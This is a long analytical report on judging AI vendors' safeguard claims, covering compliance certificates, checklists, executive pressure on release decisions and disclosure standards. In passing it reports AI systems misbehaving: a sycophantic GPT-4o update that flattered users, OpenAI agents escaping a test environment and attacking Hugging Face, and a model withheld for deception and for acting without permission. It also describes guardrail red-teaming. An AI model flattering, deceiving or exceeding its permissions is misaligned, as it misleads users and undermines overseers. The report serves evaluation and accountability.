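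Asking for the underlying evidence works even when the buyer has no special expertise. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and check that evidence for them exists. If half the controls on a long list lacked evidence, a random check of five would find at least one of them about 97% of the time, compared with about 41% if only a tenth lacked it.

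### LiteLLM's certificate and its breach

One of Delve's reported customers was LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. LiteLLM advertised certification under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work.

On March 24, 2026, days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software designed to steal passwords and other credentials. They stayed available for about 40 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically when LiteLLM built its software. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's setup did not restrict which version it used. The scanner ran where it could read the credentials for publishing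 new releases, so the attackers could take them.

Nothing published shows that a weak certificate caused the breach, though the timing made the two stories easy to connect. A careful auditor might have objected to the exposed credentials, or might have missed them while testing other controls. TechInformed dates the tampering with Trivy to March 19, five days before the attack on LiteLLM, so an audit of an earlier period could not have found the tampering.

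The LiteLLM incident shows why the existence of a control is weak evidence of protection. The attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM was running, which is the kind of control a company would list in a SOC 2 report.

At the end of March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification with Vanta, another seller of compliance software, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the work. Customers now have better reason to believe that the controls LiteLLM describes are operating, but the report doesn't show that a similar attack would fail.

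### What the accountants' institute has said

The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy described the problem in February 2026, before DeepDelver's post. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that software vendors were promising compliance within weeks or even hours and sending customers to small audit firms that signed large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some reports that "you just know it's a template". He and the other accountants in the article compete with the cheaper firms, so they stand to gain from the complaint, but anyone with several reports can check it by comparing them.

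In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warned accountants about deals in which a software vendor sets the audit fee or deadline, or supplies most of the auditor's clients. It added that advertising a "100% pass rate" may break the profession's rules.

The AICPA set out the clearest standard in May for its peer review program, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that a firm's audits are "nonconforming", meaning they don't meet professional standards, if they ignore each client's particular risks and so produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who see signs of this should compare several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. From June 1, the AICPA planned to contact reviewers before they inspected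 firms that do SOC 2 work.

None of this guidance names Delve or makes a finding about its auditors. But if the text DeepDelver found also appeared in final reports, those audits would probably fail the May standard. Pawlicki says most service companies hire credible firms and most accountants use the software properly, but she gives no figures.

Better peer review would make it more likely that an auditor tested what the report describes. But a properly tested control can still be a poor safeguard, which is the problem Michael Power identified when he wrote about hospital audits.

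### Why certified websites were less trustworthy

A certificate can even be a bad sign if the worst companies are the most eager to get it. The economist Benjamin Edelman found this pattern with website trust seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, gave its seal to sites that met its privacy rules.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails. This software could catch sites that spread spyware or sent spam, whatever the sites had promised. Among about half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor's tests found 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified ones untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

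He explained the result by self-selection. TRUSTe relied heavily on what applicants told it, so a dishonest site could get a seal fairly easily. Such a site also had more to gain from a seal than a retailer that customers already trusted did. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter requirements, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than average. A hard test can reverse the effect of self-selection, much as the hard audit in the invented guardrail market kept strong vendors in business.

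Certified sites might have looked worse because they were larger and did more things that could go wrong. Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and the gap remained. It is also possible that some sites kept their privacy promises and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests, which covered different behavior. Those sites deserved their seals, but visitors who took the seal as a sign of general safety overrated it. (Edelman was an adviser to SiteAdvisor, although its data came from automated tests.)

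In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and early 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Even so, about 95% of TRUSTe's certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so a seal was not a good reason to avoid a site. The study also doesn't show that AI vendors with certificates are worse than those without. Large customers often require a SOC 2 report, so both good and bad vendors need one. When nearly every vendor has the same certificate, self-selection matters less, but the certificate also does little to help a buyer choose between them.

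### How one answer can support ten claims

Vendors often present several certificates together, and a buyer may treat each as separate evidence. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how several compliance claims can depend on a single answer a company gave about itself.

CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE are two EU-funded platforms that help small firms assess their own compliance with cybersecurity rules. Many rules overlap, so the platforms link similar questions. When an employee answers one, the software copies the answer and its supporting document to every linked question, including those linked only through a chain of others. An AI assistant can suggest new links, and each link that users accept spreads later answers to more questions.

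Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that depend on one answer as

A ≈ 1 + k(F − 1)

where F is the number of sets of rules and k is a measure of how densely the questions are linked across them. With four sets of rules and a k of 3, one answer supports about ten claims. They call this an upper limit for a given platform, but because the software follows chains of links, some groups of questions could be larger.

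In one example, an employee answers "yes" when asked whether the firm's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan as evidence. The platform copies "yes" to three more questions under three sets of rules. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are wrong.

Copying an answer makes errors occur together, even if it doesn't increase their average number. Suppose an employee gets one answer in ten wrong. Ten separate answers would contain one error on average and would almost never all be wrong. If the software copies one answer ten times, the average is still one error, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong. A buyer may take ten matching claims as confirmation of one another, although they contain no more information than one. Copying can also add errors when an answer is right for the first question but wrong for a linked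 one.

Kekatos and colleagues describe the software's design but did not measure how people use it. They propose measuring how quickly people answer and how often they reuse a document, among other things, but have not yet done so. They also rated 13 compliance tools on how well their design guards against the problem. Their own two platforms scored lowest, partly because they could inspect the code for those, whereas they rated the commercial tools from public descriptions. Their examples concern cybersecurity, but people could copy an answer about an AI guardrail in the same way.

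They would keep copying, which saves small firms a lot of repeated work, but recommend that the platform ask the user to confirm an answer before copying it over an existing one or to a mandatory question.

### The case for checklists

Checklists have saved lives in work where experts sometimes forget a simple step. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after surgical teams began using a 19-item checklist, which included confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement.

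In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues ran a randomized test with 17 operating-room teams in simulated emergencies. Teams missed 6% of critical steps when they had a checklist and 23% when they worked from memory.

The results were much weaker when a government required checklists across a whole health system. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The hospitals reported near-universal use of the checklists, but they may have used them less carefully than they reported, or their staff may have forgotten fewer steps to begin with.

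Pilots can also complete a checklist without setting up the plane correctly. American pilots adopted checklists after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked, and airlines have depended on checklists ever since. But in August 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 went through their checklist in Dallas and gave the correct response for the wing flaps, even though the flaps were not set. The plane crashed on takeoff, and 14 people died.

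Checklists seem to work best when each item has a known connection to the outcome, the people doing the work can check it directly, and someone has the authority to stop the work if it fails. Pronovost and colleagues met these conditions in a 2006 study of more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, which used a short list of precautions against catheter infections. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and staff received regular figures on infections. The average infection rate fell by about two thirds or more within 18 months. The hospitals could tell from the infection figures whether the precautions were working, which they could not have told from completed checklists.

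Some AI safeguards fit these conditions. A checklist item requiring staff to try opening an outside website from each test machine would probably have revealed Anthropic and Irregular's setup error. OpenAI could have required staff to confirm that its reasoning monitors were on before each test. These checks need no new science, and requiring them makes a firm that would otherwise skip them safer.

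A checklist is much less useful against a problem that nobody has thought of. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws in a package service that staff had deliberately included in the setup. A developer also can't reduce the quality of a guardrail to a yes-or-no item until someone has decided which attacks to test and how many misses are acceptable.

### The questions a certificate can answer

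A buyer can learn from a sound certificate or attestation report whether a vendor has basic practices in place. Depending on its scope, the document may show that former employees lose access to customer data, that someone is responsible for AI risks, or that a guardrail was running on the days an auditor sampled. These facts matter to a buyer such as a hospital, which could suffer as much from a stolen password as from a harmful AI answer.

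The buyer also needs to check that the document covers the right product and period. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking how old the observation period is and what has changed since. If the vendor replaced its model last month, the auditor may never have examined the system the hospital is about to use.

None of the three documents normally shows how often the safeguard fails. A vendor could change that by making performance one of its controls. For example, it might commit to releasing a new version only if the guardrail catches at least 90% of harmful requests in a test set its developers have never seen. An auditor could then confirm that the vendor ran the test and that each released version passed. The buyer would then have evidence about how well the guardrail works, at least against attacks like those in the test.

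## How does pressure from executives change what is believed about safeguards?

After a vendor tests a safeguard, someone must decide whether the result is good enough to release the product. That person is often an executive who has promised investors a launch date or customers a new feature. Pressure from executives could inflate confidence in at least four ways. Testers who get less time find fewer problems. Decision-makers can interpret mixed results favorably. Doubts may never reach the people in charge, because staff keep quiet or managers don't pass them on. A company can also rewrite a safety commitment that would have delayed or blocked a release.

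Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. It rarely includes what executives wanted or said, so outsiders usually have to guess how much pressure there was.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days and that testers had fewer resources. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes got less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless".

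OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework.

Shorter testing makes a clean result less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a particular serious flaw exists and, if it does, testers have a 2% chance of finding it each day.

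| Time spent testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance the flaw exists if testers find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 97% | 3% |
| 7 days | 13% | 46% |

An executive who gives "no serious flaws found" the same weight after a week of testing as after six months will badly overrate the product. Automation could make up for the lost time if it made each day of testing about 26 times as productive, but only for the kinds of flaw that the automated tests look for.

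The reports are good evidence that OpenAI's testers had less time. But nobody has published a count of the flaws they missed before and after the change, so the reports don't show that anyone's confidence stayed the same when it should have fallen.

### The GPT-4o release

Two weeks after that story, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's review.

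The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved.

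| Check | What it found | Why it could miss sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions | Results generally looked good, especially on behavior | No test used to approve launches tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | The measures did not show in enough detail whether the model was flattering people |
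| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off | Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop releases.

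OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, citing the positive response from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

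The users' response was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well on such a test, so a good result could not rule out sycophancy. Only the experts could notice the problem, but they had just an impression to set against the numbers from the other checks.

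This is a clear case of a company reading mixed results favorably. It is much weaker evidence of executive pressure, because OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or mention a deadline or a rival. The testers' warning may also look stronger in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, their unease would have been a poor guide, but OpenAI hasn't reported how often they felt uneasy.

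Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

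### Doubts that do not travel upward

The people who approved the GPT-4o update at least heard the testers' doubts. An executive who never hears such doubts can become overconfident without ignoring anyone.

Suppose staff have doubts about 80% of unsafe products and 20% of safe ones, and an executive starts out 70% confident that a product is safe. If every doubt reaches the executive, hearing no doubts should raise that confidence to about 90%. But if a doubt has to get past three managers, and each passes on 60% of what they hear, only about 22% of doubts arrive. Hearing no doubts should then raise the executive's confidence to about 73%. An executive who doesn't know how much the managers filter out will still end up about 90% confident.

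Interview studies suggest why staff or managers might hold back. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* and found that companies often dealt with the harms of AI only after outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organized around launches, and to defend hard-to-measure goals when managers rewarded measurable ones. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk. Both studies predate today's AI agents and relied on people whose work made them likely to notice such obstacles.

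Staff at AI developers have made similar complaints in public. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details. In 2025 a former OpenAI employee told a reporter that the company kept information about safety procedures so compartmentalized that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

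### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. When the news broke on October 1, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three defended their conduct in a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

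| Researcher | Relevant work | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along |
| Wang | Helped lead the company's work on safety cases | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident |
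| Balesni | Worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |

The three also deny leaking information for a September article about whether OpenAI's Astra models were becoming harder to monitor. They say the article hurt their own work on the problem.

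OpenAI disputes their version. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

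Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. A company may have good reasons not to describe a personnel investigation in public, and people who lose their jobs have a reason to prefer a more honorable explanation. All three could also have broken a rule while doing work that OpenAI needed, especially if the rule was new or unclear.

The effect on other employees depends less on which side is right than on what they believe happened. An employee who believes that the three lost their jobs for talking to outside evaluators will be more careful about talking to them, even if OpenAI had a different reason. Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral, write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff on the question. They also write that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*,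 so a large number of staff had recently been willing to take a public position.

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. That would help whatever the truth about the dismissals, because staff who don't know what is allowed tend to avoid even permitted contact. They also urged the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to limit outside evaluators' access. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's staff answering its questions, and an evaluator who hears only guarded answers may overrate the company's safeguards too.

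### Commitments rewritten before they apply

A company can protect itself against future pressure by promising what it will do. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to use stricter safeguards, and if it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and release. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause.

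In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But the company gives three reasons why the stricter levels still to come would not work as planned:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
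- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favor competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organization RAND called its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it said this would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now publishes a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

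*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes another of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise can therefore make a company's beliefs less accurate, because the people interpreting ambiguous tests know what one of the answers would trigger. Anthropic says that in unclear cases it took the precautionary course and added the safeguards. It adopted its stricter protections for relevant models in May 2025, so the incentive did not always determine its decisions.

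Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, and outside review of those reports is required only in narrow circumstances. However, no existing protection became weaker. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but they came to think that a company should admit its limits rather than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

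Readers had probably overrated Anthropic's old policy. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The first version limited this exception to an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Williams and Freund write that many people still took the commitment to pause as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. The new policy offers less protection on paper, but outsiders who read it are less likely to expect something the company won't do.

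A defender of the revision argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, because a company that fears criticism for every change will keep policies that don't work. That is fair, but a promise the company can revise whenever it likes gives outsiders little assurance. Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so an outsider relying on a particular clause would have to check that it was still there.

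The February revision is only partial evidence that commercial pressure changes commitments. Anthropic says that competition was a reason, but it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and its argument that one company cannot achieve some safeguards alone could be correct. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A statement that a model meets a company's framework can therefore cover less after a revision, even if the wording stays the same.

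### Confidence at companies that use AI

Executives at a bank or hospital can pressure staff too, for example by announcing that every department will use an AI assistant by the end of the year. The employee responsible for testing the assistant's safeguards then has a reason to find them adequate. DeepDelver describes this kind of pressure in a compliance review, where the writer's employer knew its policies were inaccurate but had no time to correct them.

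Surveys give a rough idea of how executives see their own controls. *Responsible AI Pulse* (2025), a survey of 975 senior executives by the consultancy EY, reported that 72% said their companies had integrated AI into most or all of their initiatives, but that only about a third of companies had responsible controls in place for their current models. EY sells advice on governing AI, so it benefits from finding that companies need it. Chief executives rated their companies' controls lower than other senior executives did, so confidence did not simply rise with rank.

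EY's survey did not compare the executives' answers with what their staff thought or what their records showed. The Forrester study that Microsoft and RSA commissioned came closer by comparing companies' ratings of their own security controls with their incidents. Both sponsors sell security products, and the study predates modern AI, but the comparison is worth repeating for AI safeguards. A company could ask managers how often they think human reviewers reject an AI agent's proposed actions, then check their answers against the logs.

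### Models that companies held back

Executives don't always choose speed. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it behaved as people wanted. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

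The decision had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company would have wanted to show progress. But OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models that month, so it still had new products to sell.

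The cancellation is also some evidence that OpenAI kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o release. In early 2025 it used tests for deception mainly to track progress, and in 2026 deception was one reason it canceled a launch. But after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had more to lose from releasing a model that exceeded its instructions, so the decision could reflect fear of another scandal as much as a stronger safety process.

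Anthropic also gave up sales in April 2026, when it limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. In June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The model's abilities therefore gave Anthropic a basis for the restriction, though the restriction also brought it publicity and attention from large customers.

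### What outsiders can infer about motive

Several motives can lead a company to the same release decision. For example, a company that cares only about its reputation would withhold a model if it expected a scandal over the release to do more harm than a delay. Reece suspected that OpenAI had arranged the Wall Street Journal's story to lower expectations for its conference. Even if it had, its safety concerns could still have been real.

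Outsiders also cannot assume that a company has a single motive. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds three days before the news that it had fired three safety researchers. Different executives may have made the two decisions for unrelated reasons.

Evidence about pressure would have to come from inside the companies. If a company set its launch date before testing began, and its testers' objections delayed launches less often when a deadline was near, pressure would be a better explanation than honest error. Emails could show whether the people who approved a release had read the objections. California may obtain such records from OpenAI in its lawsuit, but outsiders will not see them for most companies.

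## What would a vendor have to disclose for a buyer to judge a safeguard?

A buyer can judge a safeguard without seeing the vendor's emails about why it released the product, which are usually private. The buyer needs to know what the vendor tested, how the tests went and what has gone wrong since. Most vendors publish only part of this. New laws in California and Europe require the largest developers to disclose more, but much of it goes to regulators, and California's law covers catastrophes rather than the failures a typical customer worries about.

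### Nine things to disclose

A true claim misleads when it leaves out a fact that would have changed the buyer's mind. Each item in this list supplies one such fact.

| What the vendor discloses | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The harms, kinds of input and product version covered | Assuming that a guardrail tested on typed English also handles pictures, or that an old result applies to a new version |
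| The number of test cases and where they came from | Trusting a rate from 50 requests, or from requests the guardrail had already met in training |
| Misses and false alarms, with and without the safeguard | Buying a guardrail that catches everything because it blocks everything, or crediting it with requests the model would have refused anyway |
| Whether testers adapted their attacks to the safeguard | Expecting a persistent attacker to do no better than a fixed list of requests |
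| Every test the vendor ran on that version | Mistaking the best of five results for a typical one |
| Who ran each test, who paid and what access the testers had | Treating a vendor's own test as independent |
| The date of each test | Relying on a result that is older than the current model or the latest attacks |
| Known failures and incidents | Assuming that nothing has gone wrong since the test |
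| What result would make the vendor withdraw the claim | Relying on a claim that no evidence could change |

A buyer needs to know how much access and time the testers had. If they studied the guardrail's code for a month and still couldn't beat it, that is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt by someone who had an ordinary account for a day. The buyer also needs to know whether the vendor could edit the findings, as the FTC alleged Evolv did.

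A vendor's list of known failures may be short because the safeguard works well or because nobody looks for failures, so the vendor should also disclose how it searches for them.

The FactSheet that vendors fill in for public agencies covers some of the same topics, but its open-ended questions let a vendor discuss testing without giving a number. The nine items work only if they require specific answers. A vendor could still invent those answers, but it would risk an FTC case like the one against Workado.

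### The 97% claim, rewritten

Suppose a vendor advertises that its guardrail "blocks 97% of harmful requests". A disclosure that covered all nine items might read:

> Version 3.2 of the guardrail screens typed English requests for help with weapons, hacking or fraud. The company has not tested it on pictures, other languages or attacks spread over several messages. In September 2026, company staff sent it 1,000 harmful requests. It blocked 594 of 600 from public collections, some of which may have been in its training data, and 376 of 400 that staff had just written. It also blocked 100 of 10,000 ordinary customer messages. The chatbot behind it answered 200 of the harmful requests without the guardrail and 26 with it. The same month, the company paid an outside firm to attack the guardrail for two weeks. The testers could see each of its decisions but not its code, and could publish without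 the company's approval. They got 45 of 50 forbidden requests through within 20 tries each. Staff ran three other tests on this version in August, with catch rates of 95%, 91% and 88%. The company learns of failures in use only from customers, who have reported 12. It has not yet fixed two of them, both involving encoded text. The company will withdraw these figures if it changes the model inside the guardrail, or if a test of 300 new requests finds a catch rate below 90%.

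The 97% is still true, since the guardrail blocked 970 of 1,000 requests. But it combines a 99% catch rate on public requests with 94% on new ones. If the company had used 900 public requests and 100 new ones, it could have advertised 98.5% for the same product.

The outside test is the most important result for a buyer who expects determined attackers. The success rate on the new requests was 6%. If each try had an independent 6% chance of success, about 71% of the forbidden requests would get through within 20 tries. The testers got 90% through, which suggests they learned from the refusals. A buyer whose users are mostly careless or curious might care more that the guardrail cut harmful answers from 200 to 26.

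The promise to withdraw the figures is meaningful only if a weak guardrail would probably trigger it. A test of 300 new requests would show a catch rate below 90% about 99% of the time if the true rate were 85%, but well under 1% of the time if it were 94%. A vendor that promised to withdraw its claim only if the rate fell below 50% would run almost no risk of having to do so, even if its guardrail were weak.

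### What companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It used 100 indicators worth one point each. Seven developers reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time.

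The companies averaged 41 points, with scores ranging from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. They disclosed much more about what their models can do than about whether their safeguards work.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added after the model's main training | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
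| How well those safeguards work | 3 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat its safeguard tests | 0 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its ability tests | 0 |

Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the three companies that published results on their safeguards. The index gives credit for disclosure, so a company could earn the point by reporting that its safeguards work badly.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many indicators and added new companies, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Some companies did stop publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

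Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks. Only four companies were in the business group, and one, Amazon, scored 39, so this is weak evidence that customers' requests lead to disclosure.

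Businesses that buy a finished AI agent may learn much less. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They relied on public material and companies' corrections, and did not test the agents. Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries.

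Agents that automate business tasks had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, although nine had published ability scores. Only four had a system card about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. An agent's tools and memory create risks that a test of the model alone can miss.

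A buyer may get too little information to judge a safeguard. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets companies build their own agents. HubSpot names the guardrail software it uses and the firm that tried to break into Breeze, and it lists certificates such as SOC 2. But Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for the break-in test.

An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing, so the company may still have run tests. Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement may also see more. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Both indexes describe 2025, so they don't capture any later improvement.

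### A standard for reporting tests

Scientists in other fields use standard checklists to report experiments. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of whether an AI model has knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with people, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, some apply if people graded the answers and others if software did. A report can meet a criterion fully, partly or not at all. The standard assesses how clearly a developer describes a test but does not assess the test's quality.

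STREAM covers dangerous knowledge rather than safeguards, but a guardrail vendor could adopt much of it. A report that follows STREAM states which safeguards were on during the test, how many times the testers ran it and how uncertain the results are. It also states how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them. Outsiders would have learned more from those last two details about OpenAI's shortened testing and the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off.

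Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM reporting standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

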